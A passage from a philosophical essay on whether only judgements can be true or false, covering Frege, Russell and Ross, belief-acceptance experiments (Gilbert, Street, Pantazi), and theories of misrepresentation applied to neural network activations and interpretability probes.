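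Rejection raises a related problem. Someone who says "If it is not raining, the match is on" rejects nothing, so "not" must be part of what she is thinking rather than a sign that she rejects it. Frege and Geach concluded that logic needs only one kind of judgement. To reject the thought that it is raining is to judge that it is not raining.

Bertrand Russell began close to Frege. In 1904, as van der Schaar recounts, he compared the difference between true and false propositions to the difference between red and white roses. But he came to doubt that there were any false propositions. When Othello wrongly judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, there is no such thing as Desdemona's love for Cassio, and Russell could not see what single object Othello might be judging. He therefore replaced the proposition with its ingredients, and made judging a relation between Othello and each of them:

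$$J(\text{Othello}, \text{Desdemona}, \text{loving}, \text{Cassio})$$

All four items exist even though Desdemona does not love Cassio. The judgement is true if Desdemona, loving and Cassio are combined in the way Othello takes them to be, and false if they are not. The items by themselves are not true or false, any more than a list is. Russell accepted that a world containing only matter would therefore contain no truths or falsehoods.

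Russell's student Ludwig Wittgenstein objected in 1913 that a correct theory must make it impossible to judge nonsense. Nobody can judge that Desdemona Cassios loving, or that a table penholders a book. But nothing in Russell's theory prevents the judging relation from holding between Othello and items that do not fit together. Russell could require that the items be able to combine into something true or false, but he would then be relying on what he had set out to eliminate, a complete thought available before anyone judges it. He soon abandoned the book he was developing the theory in.

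The secretary's reasoning raises a similar difficulty. Someone can say "If Desdemona loves Cassio, Othello has reason to be jealous" without anyone judging that she loves him. On Russell's theory, only a judgement could unite the ingredients of the first clause, so it is unclear how that clause could contribute a truth value to the whole sentence.

### Propositions as types of act

Scott Soames and Peter Hanks have more recently tried to explain propositions by what thinkers do. Both find it mysterious how one of Frege's timeless objects could represent anything. People obviously do represent things, so Soames and Hanks identify a proposition with a type of act. Someone who thinks of the sky as grey predicates greyness of the sky. The proposition that the sky is grey is the type of act that everyone who thinks this way performs, and it is true if the sky is as they represent it.

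Philosophers disagree about whether predicating commits the thinker to anything. Soames thinks it doesn't. On his view, a person who merely imagines a grey sky has already predicated greyness of it, but to judge that the sky is grey she must also endorse what she has represented. Geach would have liked this view, since, as Speaks observes in *The Normativity of Content and 'the Frege Point'*, he sometimes said that one can predicate something without asserting it. For Soames, then, a thought can be true even if it is merely entertained. If there are also types of act that nobody has performed, just as there are sequences of chess moves that nobody has played, then some thoughts may be true although nobody has ever had them.

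Hanks thinks that predicating does commit the thinker. To predicate greyness of the sky is to sort it with the grey things, and a person can sort correctly or incorrectly. He argues that a neutral act could not be true or false, because the thinker would have taken no position. For example, someone who is still wondering which pile a marble belongs in has not sorted it correctly or incorrectly.

Conditionals are a problem for Hanks, since the secretary says "if it is raining" without taking a position on the weather. He answers that she performs the usual act but that the word "if" cancels it. The act then lacks its normal consequences, much as an actor who says "I promise to marry you" on stage has no obligation to marry anyone. The clause expresses the same type of act whether or not the act is cancelled, so Hanks can say that the clause has the same content in both premises of the argument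 about rain. Geach had similarly thought it possible that every thought is assertoric unless it is part of a more complicated one, but he would have given up this idea sooner than the Frege point.

Critics reply that an actor who says "I promise" on stage has not made a promise. If cancelled predication is like that, the secretary has not predicated anything, and it is hard to see where her clause gets its content. If she has predicated something without committing herself, then predication without commitment is possible, as Soames says and Hanks denies. Hanks can insist that a cancelled act still belongs to the committal type, just as a chess move that the players agree to take back was still a move. But the player did make that move before taking it back, whereas the secretary was never committed to the claim about rain.

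The critics seem to be right about this, but even if Hanks could answer them, that would do little to support the old thesis. He explains truth by starting from acts that commit the thinker, but he still needs the secretary's clause to be true or false even though she doesn't commit herself either way.

### Ross's defence of judgement

In *False Judgment*, James Ross defends the old thesis that only judgements are intrinsically true or false. In his view, people call sentences and statements true only derivatively, because of the judgements they express. The same sentence can express a true judgement on one occasion and a false one on another. Ross says there are no truths or falsehoods just lying on a piece of paper, any more than prayer books can pray. Some grammatical sentences express nothing that a person could think. For example, anyone can utter "This judgement is false", but Ross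 holds that nobody can make that judgement.

These are good reasons not to treat sentences as the primary truth-bearers. Frege would have agreed, since he attributed truth to the thoughts that sentences express. Ross separately objects to propositions in *Truth II*, arguing that postulating abstract objects does not explain how something in the world, such as a friend's misunderstanding, comes to be what somebody is thinking. That is a fair challenge to Frege's theory of thoughts, but the argument about rain doesn't depend on that theory. It requires only that the secretary's clause have the same content before and after she goes outside.

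Ross knows that logicians call "q and not q" false even when nobody has asserted it. He takes them to mean that it would express a false judgement if somebody believed and stated it. Geach called this reply a sulk. It also fails for the thought that nobody is judging anything. Before there were any minds, things were as this thought represents them. But if somebody had judged it then, her judgement would have been false, because she would have been judging something. So an unjudged thought does not always have the truth value that a judgement of it would have had.

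Ross could say that the imagined judgement should be compared with the world as it was without the person making it. But then the state of the world settles whether the thought is true, and the judgement only supplies the content for comparison. He says something similar about the thought that the earth existed before humans, which is true only if the earth did exist then, whether or not any human ever came to think so. His thesis is easier to defend as a claim about explanation, that an account of truth has to begin with thinkers because without them nothing would be about anything. Frege would have rejected that too, but the argument about rain does not refute it.

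### Being false and being mistaken

Ross remarks that there are no false judgements that no one makes, and adds that this is trivial. It is, but it also explains why the old thesis seemed right. A content is false if things are not as it represents them. For someone to be mistaken, she must also take that content to be true:

$$S \text{ is mistaken about } p \iff S \text{ takes } p \text{ to be true, and } p \text{ is false}$$

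On a dry day, the thought that it is raining is false. A secretary who says "if it is raining" has this false thought in mind but has made no mistake, and neither has a colleague who asks whether it is raining. A man who puts up his umbrella because he thinks it is raining has the same thought in mind, but he is mistaken. If it were raining, the thought would be true and he would be right, without any change in his attitude.

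A man who falls asleep wrongly convinced that it is raining is still mistaken while he sleeps. The old thesis that only judgements can be true or false therefore needs a small correction, because a standing belief can also be mistaken.

Frege describes judging as recognising a truth, which makes mistakes slightly puzzling, since a person can recognise only what is there. The Frege scholar Mark Textor concludes that Frege did not allow for false judgements. On that reading, the man with the umbrella tried to judge and failed. Van der Schaar disagrees, pointing out that Frege calls reasoning from false premises a pseudo-inference but does not call taking a false thought to be true a pseudo-judgement. On either reading, the man went wrong by treating the thought as true, which the secretary did not do.

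A neural network that handles conditionals correctly must process some contents without treating them as true. Suppose a researcher finds, on a dry day, that a network's activations represent that it is raining. She may have found something false, but to show that the network is mistaken, she would also need evidence that it treats this content differently from the same content in "If it is raining, the ground is wet."

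## Experiments on whether people can understand a claim without accepting it

The secretary who says "If it is raining, the match is off" seems to understand the first clause without accepting it, but she might accept for a moment that it is raining and take it back too quickly to notice. Frege's arguments mainly concern what the clause contributes to her reasoning, so they don't rule this out. Psychologists have been testing this possibility since 1990, using two models named after Descartes and Spinoza.

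### Spinoza on affirmation

Descartes held that a person first understands an idea, and that her will then accepts it, rejects it or holds back. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza denied that accepting or rejecting an idea is a separate act from understanding it. In proposition 49 of the second part of his *Ethics* (1677), he claims that the mind affirms and denies nothing beyond what its ideas already involve.

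Spinoza's example is the claim that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Nobody can affirm this without having the idea of a triangle. Spinoza adds that the idea of a triangle must also involve this affirmation, and concludes that the affirmation belongs to the nature of the idea. His second claim is hard to accept, since children recognise triangles years before they learn the theorem. Spinoza could answer that a child's idea of a triangle is incomplete, but most of the ideas people have are incomplete by that standard, and it is unclear why the argument should apply to them.

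Spinoza also discusses someone who imagines a winged horse. He says that if she had nothing else in mind, she would regard the horse as present and have no reason to doubt it. She doubts it only because she has other ideas that exclude the horse's existence or perceives that her idea of it is inadequate. This is the opposite of Locke's view of the centaur. Some recent interpreters try to explain Spinoza's "affirmation" as a form of striving for self-preservation. In *Affirmation, Judgment, and Epistemic Theodicy in Descartes and Spinoza*, Lin finds difficulties in Spinoza's argument too, but objects that this interpretation loses the connection Spinoza saw between affirmation and truth.

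### The two models

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) made the disagreement testable. They compare the mind to a library where the librarian has to tell fiction from nonfiction. She could put a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every other book, or she could tag only the novels. Both systems work once she has read all the books. But if someone slips a new novel onto the shelves, a librarian who uses two colours will see that it has no tag and say she doesn't know what it is, while one who tags only novels will take it for nonfiction.

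On the Cartesian model, a person stores a statement untagged when she understands it, and tags it as true or false once she has assessed it. On the Spinozan model, an untagged statement counts as true, so she has to tag only the false ones. If something interrupts her before she tags a false statement, it still counts as true. The Spinozan model therefore predicts that interruption will make people remember more false statements as true, but not more true statements as false. The Cartesian model gives no reason to expect this difference, since interruption should interfere with both kinds of tag.

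Spinoza did not mention tags. His remark about the winged horse also seems to allow that someone with a strong contrary idea never accepts that the horse exists. The psychologists' model is stricter, because in it acceptance always comes first.

### The original experiments

In the first experiment, 35 students read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". They thought they were learning Hopi, a Native American language, but the words were nonsense. After most statements the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end they saw the statements again as questions, and answered "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

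| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| True statements remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| False statements remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

The Spinozan model predicts this pattern, but the evidence is limited. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the figures of 35% and 33% are based on about 70 answers. If interruption had no effect, a change as large as the one from 21% to 33% would still occur by chance about 7 times in 100.

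The second experiment used smiling faces instead of sentences. Women watched videos of 16 men and learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending. Interruption reduced correct answers about false smiles from 65% to 35%, but barely changed those about true smiles (65% against 60%). It made no difference whether the women learned that a smile was false before or after they saw it. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people cannot choose to start from disbelief. But the analysis included only 18 women, and each saw just one interrupted false smile in each order, so it could easily have missed a difference.

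The third experiment involved no interruption. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, such as that it has white fur. They then judged statements about glarks, some of which they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier without having to judge them. Speed-reading a true statement first raised the share of correct judgements from 91.6% to 95.9%. Speed-reading a false one, such as that glarks have brown fur, lowered it from 83.1% to 75.5%, meaning that students more often called the statement true.

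Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, measured decisions as well as memory. Participants acting as judges read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other less serious. Half of the participants were distracted by having to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, undistracted participants recommended 6.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look less serious, and 7.03 years when they made it look worse. Distracted participants recommended 5.83 years in the first case and nearly twice as long in the second. In a further experiment, about a college student, time pressure had a similar effect to distraction.

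### Remembering and guessing

Students who have forgotten whether a statement was true have to guess, and if they tend to guess "true", their answers will seem to support Spinoza's view. Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection. When their students wrongly thought they had seen a new statement before, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%). The students also answered no more slowly when they mistook interrupted false statements for true ones, so they did not seem especially unsure.

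However, the new statements are a poor guide to what people do when they recognise a statement but have forgotten its label. Suppose a student remembers the label with probability $d$, and otherwise guesses "true" with probability $g$. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{true}) = d + (1-d)\,g$$

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{false}) = d + (1-d)(1-g)$$

If $d$ is 0.4 and $g$ is 0.5, she gets 70% of the true statements and 70% of the false ones right. If interruption halves $d$ to 0.2 for both kinds of statement and raises $g$ to 0.625, she still gets 70% of the true statements right, but only 50% of the false ones. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern of the Hopi experiment, even though interruption has damaged her memory for truth and falsity equally.

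Psychologists in Germany later repeated the Hopi experiment with 86 students and used a more detailed version of this calculation. The raw percentages were similar to those from 1990, with interruption reducing correct answers about false statements but not about true ones. After correcting for guessing, however, they found that interruption had worsened memory for the label "true", had no detectable effect on memory for "false", and had made students more likely to guess "true". In a companion experiment, 65 students learned trivia for an imaginary quiz show, and interruption worsened memory for both labels.

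The Spinozan model can explain why people guess "true", since in that model people treat every untagged statement as true. But it cannot easily explain why interruption would damage memory for the label "true", which nobody would need to store. The Hopi result does not fit a Cartesian model in which people always tag both kinds of statement, either. More plausibly, people store whichever label is useful. A language learner gets a translation from "A twyrin is a doctor" if it is true and almost nothing if it is false, whereas a quiz contestant can use both kinds of information.

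Another way to deal with guessing is to let people say they don't know. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, found that people leaned towards "true" when they had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could say they were undecided. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, added this option to a version of the 1990 design. Students watched silent eight-second videos of people talking, learned whether each speaker had lied, and sometimes had to respond to a tone. The 42 students who later had to answer "lie" or "truth" chose "truth" 56% of the time for videos with a tone and 47% of the time for the rest. Another 39 students could also answer "unsure". With their "unsure" answers left out, they chose "truth" 51% and 48% of the time, and the difference was not significant.

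An "unsure" option doesn't always have the same effect. In an earlier lie-detection experiment with 79 people, those who could say they were unsure were more inclined to believe the speakers, which surprised the researchers. People might also believe something unconsciously while reporting that they are unsure. Street and Kingstone reply to this objection that the evidence for the Spinozan model also consists of people's reports, so anyone who dismisses such reports must dismiss that evidence too.

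Street and Richardson think that people who are unsure make an informed guess, and that "true" is usually a good one because most people tell the truth most of the time. If so, the tendency to guess "true" should change with what people expect. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, they told participants that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be truthful, and these expectations influenced participants' judgements from early on. If people always began by believing what they heard, their expectations should not affect their judgements that early.

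### What the statements are about

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, pointed out that people learn almost nothing from being told that a twyrin is not a doctor. Other falsehoods are informative. Someone who does not own a television is unusual, and people may remember her that way instead of storing "owns a television" with a tag marking it as false. Twenty students saw 48 statements about people in photographs, each labelled true or false. Interruption had the same effect as in 1990 when the falsehood was uninformative, but when it was informative, interruption did not affect how well students remembered that the statement was false.

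This limits the earlier finding but doesn't refute the Spinozan model. The students might have accepted each statement for an instant and then rejected it so easily that the tone came too late to interfere. Hasson and colleagues' second experiment tested the model more directly. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", then quickly decided whether a string of letters was an English word. People recognise a word faster when something has just brought its meaning to mind. Students took 626 milliseconds to recognise words like "optimist" if they knew the statement was true, 721 if they knew it was false, and 698 if they did not yet know. If they had treated the undecided statements as true, their time for those should have been close to 626 milliseconds.

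However, the students had four seconds to read each statement, which is plenty of time to accept it briefly and then stop accepting it. The experiment does count against Gilbert's further prediction that people will go on treating a statement as true when they have no means of assessing it.

Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann found the pattern Spinoza's view predicts for claims that people know little about, such as "toothpaste contains sulphur", but not for claims they can check against what they know, such as "soft soap is edible". This result may fit Spinoza's own account, since he thought that people doubt that a winged horse exists because of their other ideas.

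### Mandelbaum's defence

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends the Spinozan model in *Thinking Is Believing* (2014). Street and Kingstone describe him as holding that acceptance is fast, unintentional and uncontrollable, and that differences in how people remember truths and falsehoods are the best kind of evidence against the Cartesian model. He also cites the finding that people take longer to process "The star is not above the cross" than "The star is above the cross", which he calls "a theoretical coup for the Spinozan". On his view, they first accept that the star is above the cross and then have to reject it.

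Street and Kingstone answer that negated sentences are usually less informative, which could explain the delay. Frege's distinction between grasping and judging suggests a simpler reply. To understand that the star is not above the cross, a person may well have to think of the star as above the cross, which would take extra time whether or not she accepts that it is. The reaction times are therefore compatible with both models, so Mandelbaum's case has to rest mostly on the memory experiments, where the correction for guessing has most weakened the evidence.

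### The present state of the evidence

The finding that false statements influence people has held up better than the explanation based on interruption. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) repeated the courtroom experiment in French. Participants heard one speaker who told only the truth and another who made only false statements, and they knew which was which. Half of them also had to count forms of the verb *avoir* as they listened. Among the 74 participants included in the analysis, false statements influenced the judgements of those who counted and those who did not to about the same extent. Both groups remembered more false statements as true than true ones as false. A version with text on a screen, much closer to the original, gave similar results with 43 participants.

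On the Spinozan model, people should mostly manage to reject a falsehood if they have time. These participants had time and a warning, but the falsehoods still affected them. This doesn't show that they accepted the statements when they first heard them. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that a statement may later seem true because it is familiar. A vivid detail can also affect someone's view of a criminal even if they never believed it, much as a novel can.

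Recent work has mostly tried to establish which statements people remember as true, and why. In *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, Ford and Nadarevic (2025) return to an experiment in which participants identified plausible statements correctly more often when the statements were true than when they were false, and try to separate the effects of memory and guessing. Overall, the evidence is now against the claim that people must accept whatever they understand. People often lean towards judging a statement true, but how far depends on what they know, what they expect and what they need the information for.

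### Acceptance and truth value

These experiments can show whether people accept claims by default, but not whether a content that nobody accepts can be true or false. The researchers who wrote the trivia questions had to count "Manama is the capital of Bahrain" as true regardless of what participants thought of it, because otherwise they could not have judged who had remembered correctly.

Neither model, even if correct, would settle the older dispute over whether only judgements can be true or false. If the Cartesian model is right, people can understand a thought without accepting it, but a defender of the old thesis can concede that. If the Spinozan model is right, the secretary briefly accepts that it is raining, but she has stopped by the time she works out what would follow, and her clause still has to contribute a truth value to the conditional. The same would apply to a language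 model that treats every statement in its prompt as true.

The experiments are relevant to who is mistaken. If the strict Spinozan model is right, anyone who understands a falsehood is mistaken, at least briefly. The secretary would make a small mistake every time she said "if it is raining" on a dry day.

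## How a state that is not a judgement can be wrong

A street map that shows a bridge in the wrong place is wrong, even though a map makes no judgements. If an activation can be wrong in the same way, a neural network could contain errors without judging anything.

### Maps, pictures and perceptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that people evaluate beliefs as true or false, memories as accurate or inaccurate, and perceptions as veridical or illusory. In each case the content sets a condition that the world may or may not meet.

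A representation, such as a picture, can be about something and still be inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of identical twins, Judy and Trudy. A photograph is of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera, even if it looks very little like her. If a scratch on the lens makes her appear to have a scar, the photograph is inaccurate, whether or not it fools anyone.

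A map can be wrong even if nobody made it. Perhaps printed maps and photographs are right or wrong only because people use them to inform each other, and a printed map gets its accuracy condition from the mapmaker's judgements, much as a red octagon at a junction means "stop" only by convention. But rats have a map in their brains that no mapmaker drew. It consists of neurons called place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in a particular location. As Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong connections, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the maze. On several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal. If an experimenter moves a wall overnight, the pattern no longer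 fits the maze.

A perception can also be wrong without any mistaken judgement. Kant's astronomer is not deceived by the rising moon, but her perception of it is still illusory, which means only that the moon is not as it looks.

### Whether accuracy is truth under another name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes describe any content that can be correct or incorrect as truth-evaluable. This is reasonable because what a map shows can be written down as a list of sentences, and the map is completely accurate if all of them are true.

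However, the map and the list behave differently. One false sentence makes the list as a whole false, whereas a map with one misplaced bridge is only slightly inaccurate. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. One could say that a map's accuracy is the proportion of its sentences that are true, but a map does not come divided into sentences. Suppose it shows 1,000 landmarks and one is in the wrong place. If the list gives the position of each landmark, 0.1% of its sentences are false. If it gives the distance between every two landmarks instead, it has

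$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

sentences, of which up to 999 are false, or 0.2%. The map is the same in both cases. Sentences can also follow "if", but nobody can draw an ordinary street map that shows only that if the bridge is closed, the ferry is running.

It seems better to treat accuracy as the broader notion and truth as the all-or-nothing kind of accuracy that propositions have. Locke could then still say that ideas are right or wrong but only propositions are true or false. But he thought that a tacit judgement supplies the standard for whether an idea is right. If the rat's place cells can be wrong without such a judgement, something else must supply the standard.

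### The disjunction problem

If a state represented whatever it correlates with, it could not be wrong. Smoke means fire in this sense, and the number of rings in a tree stump means the tree's age. If Colleen's spots mean in this sense that she has measles, then she has measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false because it means the same thing whether she has them or not.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (johnswentworth and Petersen, 2025), a dialogue between an AI alignment researcher and a philosopher, gives the example of a man who looks out of his window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The cow has set off a state in his brain that horses normally set off. If the state represents whatever sets it off, it represents "horse or cow at night", and the man has made no mistake, because there is a cow outside at night. Any other error would disappear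 in the same way, because whatever caused it would become part of what the state means. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a statement or description with "or" in it.

Better statistics do not help. Suppose that the state has occurred 100 times, 95 times because of a horse and 5 times because of a cow at night. Then

$$P(\text{horse} \mid \text{state}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{horse or cow at night} \mid \text{state}) = 1.$$

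The broader description fits the data better, so a researcher who looks only for the closest correlation will always prefer it.

Dennis Stampe, who started much of the modern debate in 1977, suggested looking only at normal conditions. In good light, cows don't set off the horse state. But in good light the state also correlates perfectly with a horse-shaped image on the retina, and it is unclear why the state should mean the animal and not the image. The state might also mean "horse in good light", which wouldn't tell us what the man's state means at night. Some unwanted causes also occur in normal conditions. Scott hears Mick talk about a childhood dog and is reminded of his own childhood cat. Nothing has gone wrong, but Scott's thought is about the cat, not the talk of dogs that prompted it.

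### Dretske, Fodor, Millikan and Shea

Fodor's own solution was that some causes depend on others. Cows at night set off the horse state only because horses do. If horses didn't set it off, an animal that merely looked like one wouldn't either. But if the man learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still set it off. So the state means "horse", and it is wrong when a cow sets it off. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. Images on the retina are a problem here too, since horses seem to set off the state only because their images do. Fodor also restricted his theory to an "intact" perceiver, which seems to mean someone whose perception works as it should.

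Other philosophers start from how things should work. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, so a thing can fail to meet the standard its function sets. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function, because the noise did not help our ancestors survive.

Fred Dretske applied this idea to correlation. In his terms, a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

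in the relevant circumstances. A doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring it, but stops doing so if people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels ring them. Indication therefore leaves no room for error. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and something can have a function without performing it.

He tested the proposal on marine bacteria that die in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake, but it is one only if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free water. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly. Both descriptions fit the bacteria's history equally well, because their ancestors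 found oxygen-free water by following the magnetic field.

Dretske's solution was to require learning, because an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of signals that its state could mean instead. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete once the animal dies. The learning requirement also seems to rule out errors by innate senses, and Dretske later restricted it to contents that explain behaviour.

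Ruth Millikan worked out what a state means by looking at whatever uses it. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), the philosopher David Papineau explains her view with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. The call is true when their response would help them survive. If they respond by climbing a tree, for example, the call may mean that there is a leopard nearby, even if a rustling bush caused it. This approach suggests that the bacteria's state is about the mud rather than the magnetic field. Swimming in the direction of the pull kept their ancestors alive only because it led away from oxygen.

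Nicholas Shea allows for more kinds of history. According to Williams, he counts natural selection, contributions to an individual's own survival, and learning from feedback, since each can make a way of behaving persist. Whatever explains why the behaviour persisted defines success. A frog snaps its tongue at small black things in the air because such things have usually been nutritious flies. Their nutritional value, rather than their colour or size, explains why the behaviour persisted, so the frog fails if it catches a pellet. For Shea, a state's content also has to help explain how the system succeeds. The distances between neural states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

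Donald Davidson imagined a perfect copy of himself that comes into existence by accident in a swamp. Oddly, these theories imply that because the copy has no history, its states have no functions and cannot be wrong about anything, although it behaves exactly like him. Neural networks did not evolve either, but Landau and Keren argue that a system's states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure.

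A reader who commented on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raised another objection. Perhaps none of the man's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, so evolution never selected against confusing one with a horse. It is then hard to see why his brain contains a faulty horse detector rather than a working detector of horses and of cows at night. The reader suggested looking at future selection instead. If a friend tells the man that it was a cow, and he stops confusing the two, then the state was faulty. But whether he is wrong tonight should not depend on whether he meets his friend tomorrow. Shea's approach offers a better answer. The state became established because the things that triggered it were horses. Cows at night played no part in that, so they are not part of its meaning, even though nothing ever selected against them.

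### Content and target

The philosopher Robert Cummins distinguishes what a state represents from what it is aimed at on a particular occasion, which he calls its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. Her state represents a cat, but its target is the paper. The two don't match, so she misrepresents the paper.

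Cummins can agree that no content is an error by itself, as Locke says of the horse-headed man and Arnauld of the idolaters' idea of God. But for Locke, a tacit judgement ties an idea to its target. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Cummins, functions can determine the target. For example, if part of the visual system has the function of classifying whatever is moving at the edge of the street, any state it produces is aimed at that thing.

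This fills the gap in Locke's argument, because a function can set the standard without a judgement. Locke could answer that applying a state to a target is itself a judgement. On that view, the frog judges that the pellet is food, and perhaps the bacteria judge that there is no oxygen above them. That would save the thesis that every error involves a judgement, but "judgement" would then mean little more than "use". Also, the woman who sees a cat in the street can realise at once that it is paper and refuse to judge that there is a cat, even though it still looks like one.

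### Harding's test for activations

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into a test for neural networks. A system performs a task, which she defines as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. She divides the system at one layer. The encoder is the part that turns an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$ at that layer, and the decoder is the part that turns the activation into the output $S(s)$:

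$$s \;\xrightarrow{\text{encoder}}\; h(s) \;\xrightarrow{\text{decoder}}\; S(s)$$

Harding's invented example involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with a small added classifier that sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. The classifier wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model treats the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Harding uses the case to work out what the researcher would have to show.

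Her information criterion requires the activations to carry information about parts of speech. The researcher trains a probe for the part of speech. Its average loss on new sentences, a measure of how badly its probabilities fit the right answers, sets a lower limit on the information:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - \text{loss}$$

Here $Z$ is the part of speech, $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation $h$ is known. If half of all words were nouns and half were verbs, $H(Z)$ would be 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits would then show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the part of speech. This figure describes the whole set of activations, because a single message carries information only relative to a code.

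The use criterion requires the model to use this information for its task. To test this, the researcher alters an activation so that all plausible probes become less certain of the part of speech, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. Harding calls this intervention "ablate". The output should then get worse in a way that makes sense. For instance, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it loses the information that "man" is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not count, because the model would still treat the subject as singular.

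To test for misrepresentation, the researcher uses an intervention called "correct". She alters the activation so that the probes' output moves towards the right answer, "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented "waltzes". If the output doesn't improve, the mistake probably arose elsewhere.

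In practice, the interventions are hard to carry out cleanly because an activation carries information about many properties at once. Changing the part of speech might also scramble what the model has computed about the sentence's structure. Nobody can train a probe for every property that might matter, so Harding treats the evidence as a matter of degree.

If such a test succeeded, it would show that BERT contains an error, even though BERT has not asserted or judged that "waltzes" is a verb. In Cummins's terms, the target is the word in this sentence and the content is *verb*. The activation is wrong because the later layers treat it as they treat activations for verbs, but the word is a noun.

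### Whether a representation must be able to go wrong

Yetman's conditions for representation are similar to Harding's, but he leaves out misrepresentation. Harding includes it because she wants representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that representations cannot explain these by themselves. A visitor who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all other roads. He adds that knowledge is a representational state but cannot be false, because nobody can know something false.

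These examples show that a representation can be inaccurate without failing, or fail without being inaccurate, but not that something could be a representation without being able to misrepresent. The upside-down map could have been inaccurate, and the highway map is inaccurate. The man who knows that there is a horse outside could have been in much the same state when there was only a cow, although nobody would then have called it knowledge.

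Yetman has a better case against making representation relative to a task, as Harding does. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how she gets from anywhere in the city to anywhere else. If a state counted as representing the streets only for one of these journeys, the explanation would lose most of its value. Dropping misrepresentation does not solve that problem, though, and it leaves no way to say that a state is wrong. (Philosophers who ask when such states amount to beliefs, such as Herrmann and Levinstein, add accuracy to their conditions.)

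Johnswentworth and Petersen think most interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, has the same gap. They imagine a network that removes noise from pictures. Given a blurry picture of a cow at night, it activates its horse direction and produces a picture of a horse. A researcher who searches for a direction that is active only when the picture contains a horse will not find one. She may conclude that the direction has several meanings, when it has one meaning and the network is sometimes wrong. To tell these apart, the dialogue suggests, she would have to ask what training had optimised the direction for. Johnswentworth does not necessarily endorse this solution, but he thinks that, unlike correlations, it at least addresses the problem.

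Another commenter replied that a concept is an arbitrary label, and that only the predictions someone makes from it can be right or wrong. If the man expects a torch to show either brown fur or black and white patches, with a 50% chance of each, then his state may mean "horse or cow at night". If he confidently expects a horse and the torch shows a cow, his prediction is wrong.

This is a useful test, and Harding's interventions work in a similar way. If BERT's activation meant only "verb, or a noun that looks like one", the later layers should have treated the sentence as possibly grammatical. But the reply does not remove the disjunction problem. The expectation of brown fur also has a content, and if cows sometimes trigger it, that content could be "brown fur" or "brown fur or black and white patches". The man's predictions help only if something other than correlation determines what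 he is predicting.

A third commenter pointed out that a "cat" feature that responds to raccoons might reflect a flaw in the method used to find it, rather than an error in the network. Even if the network's own cat detector does respond to raccoons, later layers may correct the error, so an error in one part does not prove that the network as a whole is wrong.

How much room there is for error depends on what counts as a representation. Baker and colleagues distinguish three grades of the concept, which they do not rank, because each suits different research:

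| A state represents something if | Whether it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| it carries information about it | No |
| the information is useful for some task, or in a format that the system could use | Yes, relative to the task or format that the researcher assumes |
| the state actually influences what the system does | Yes, if it leads the system to act as though things were otherwise |

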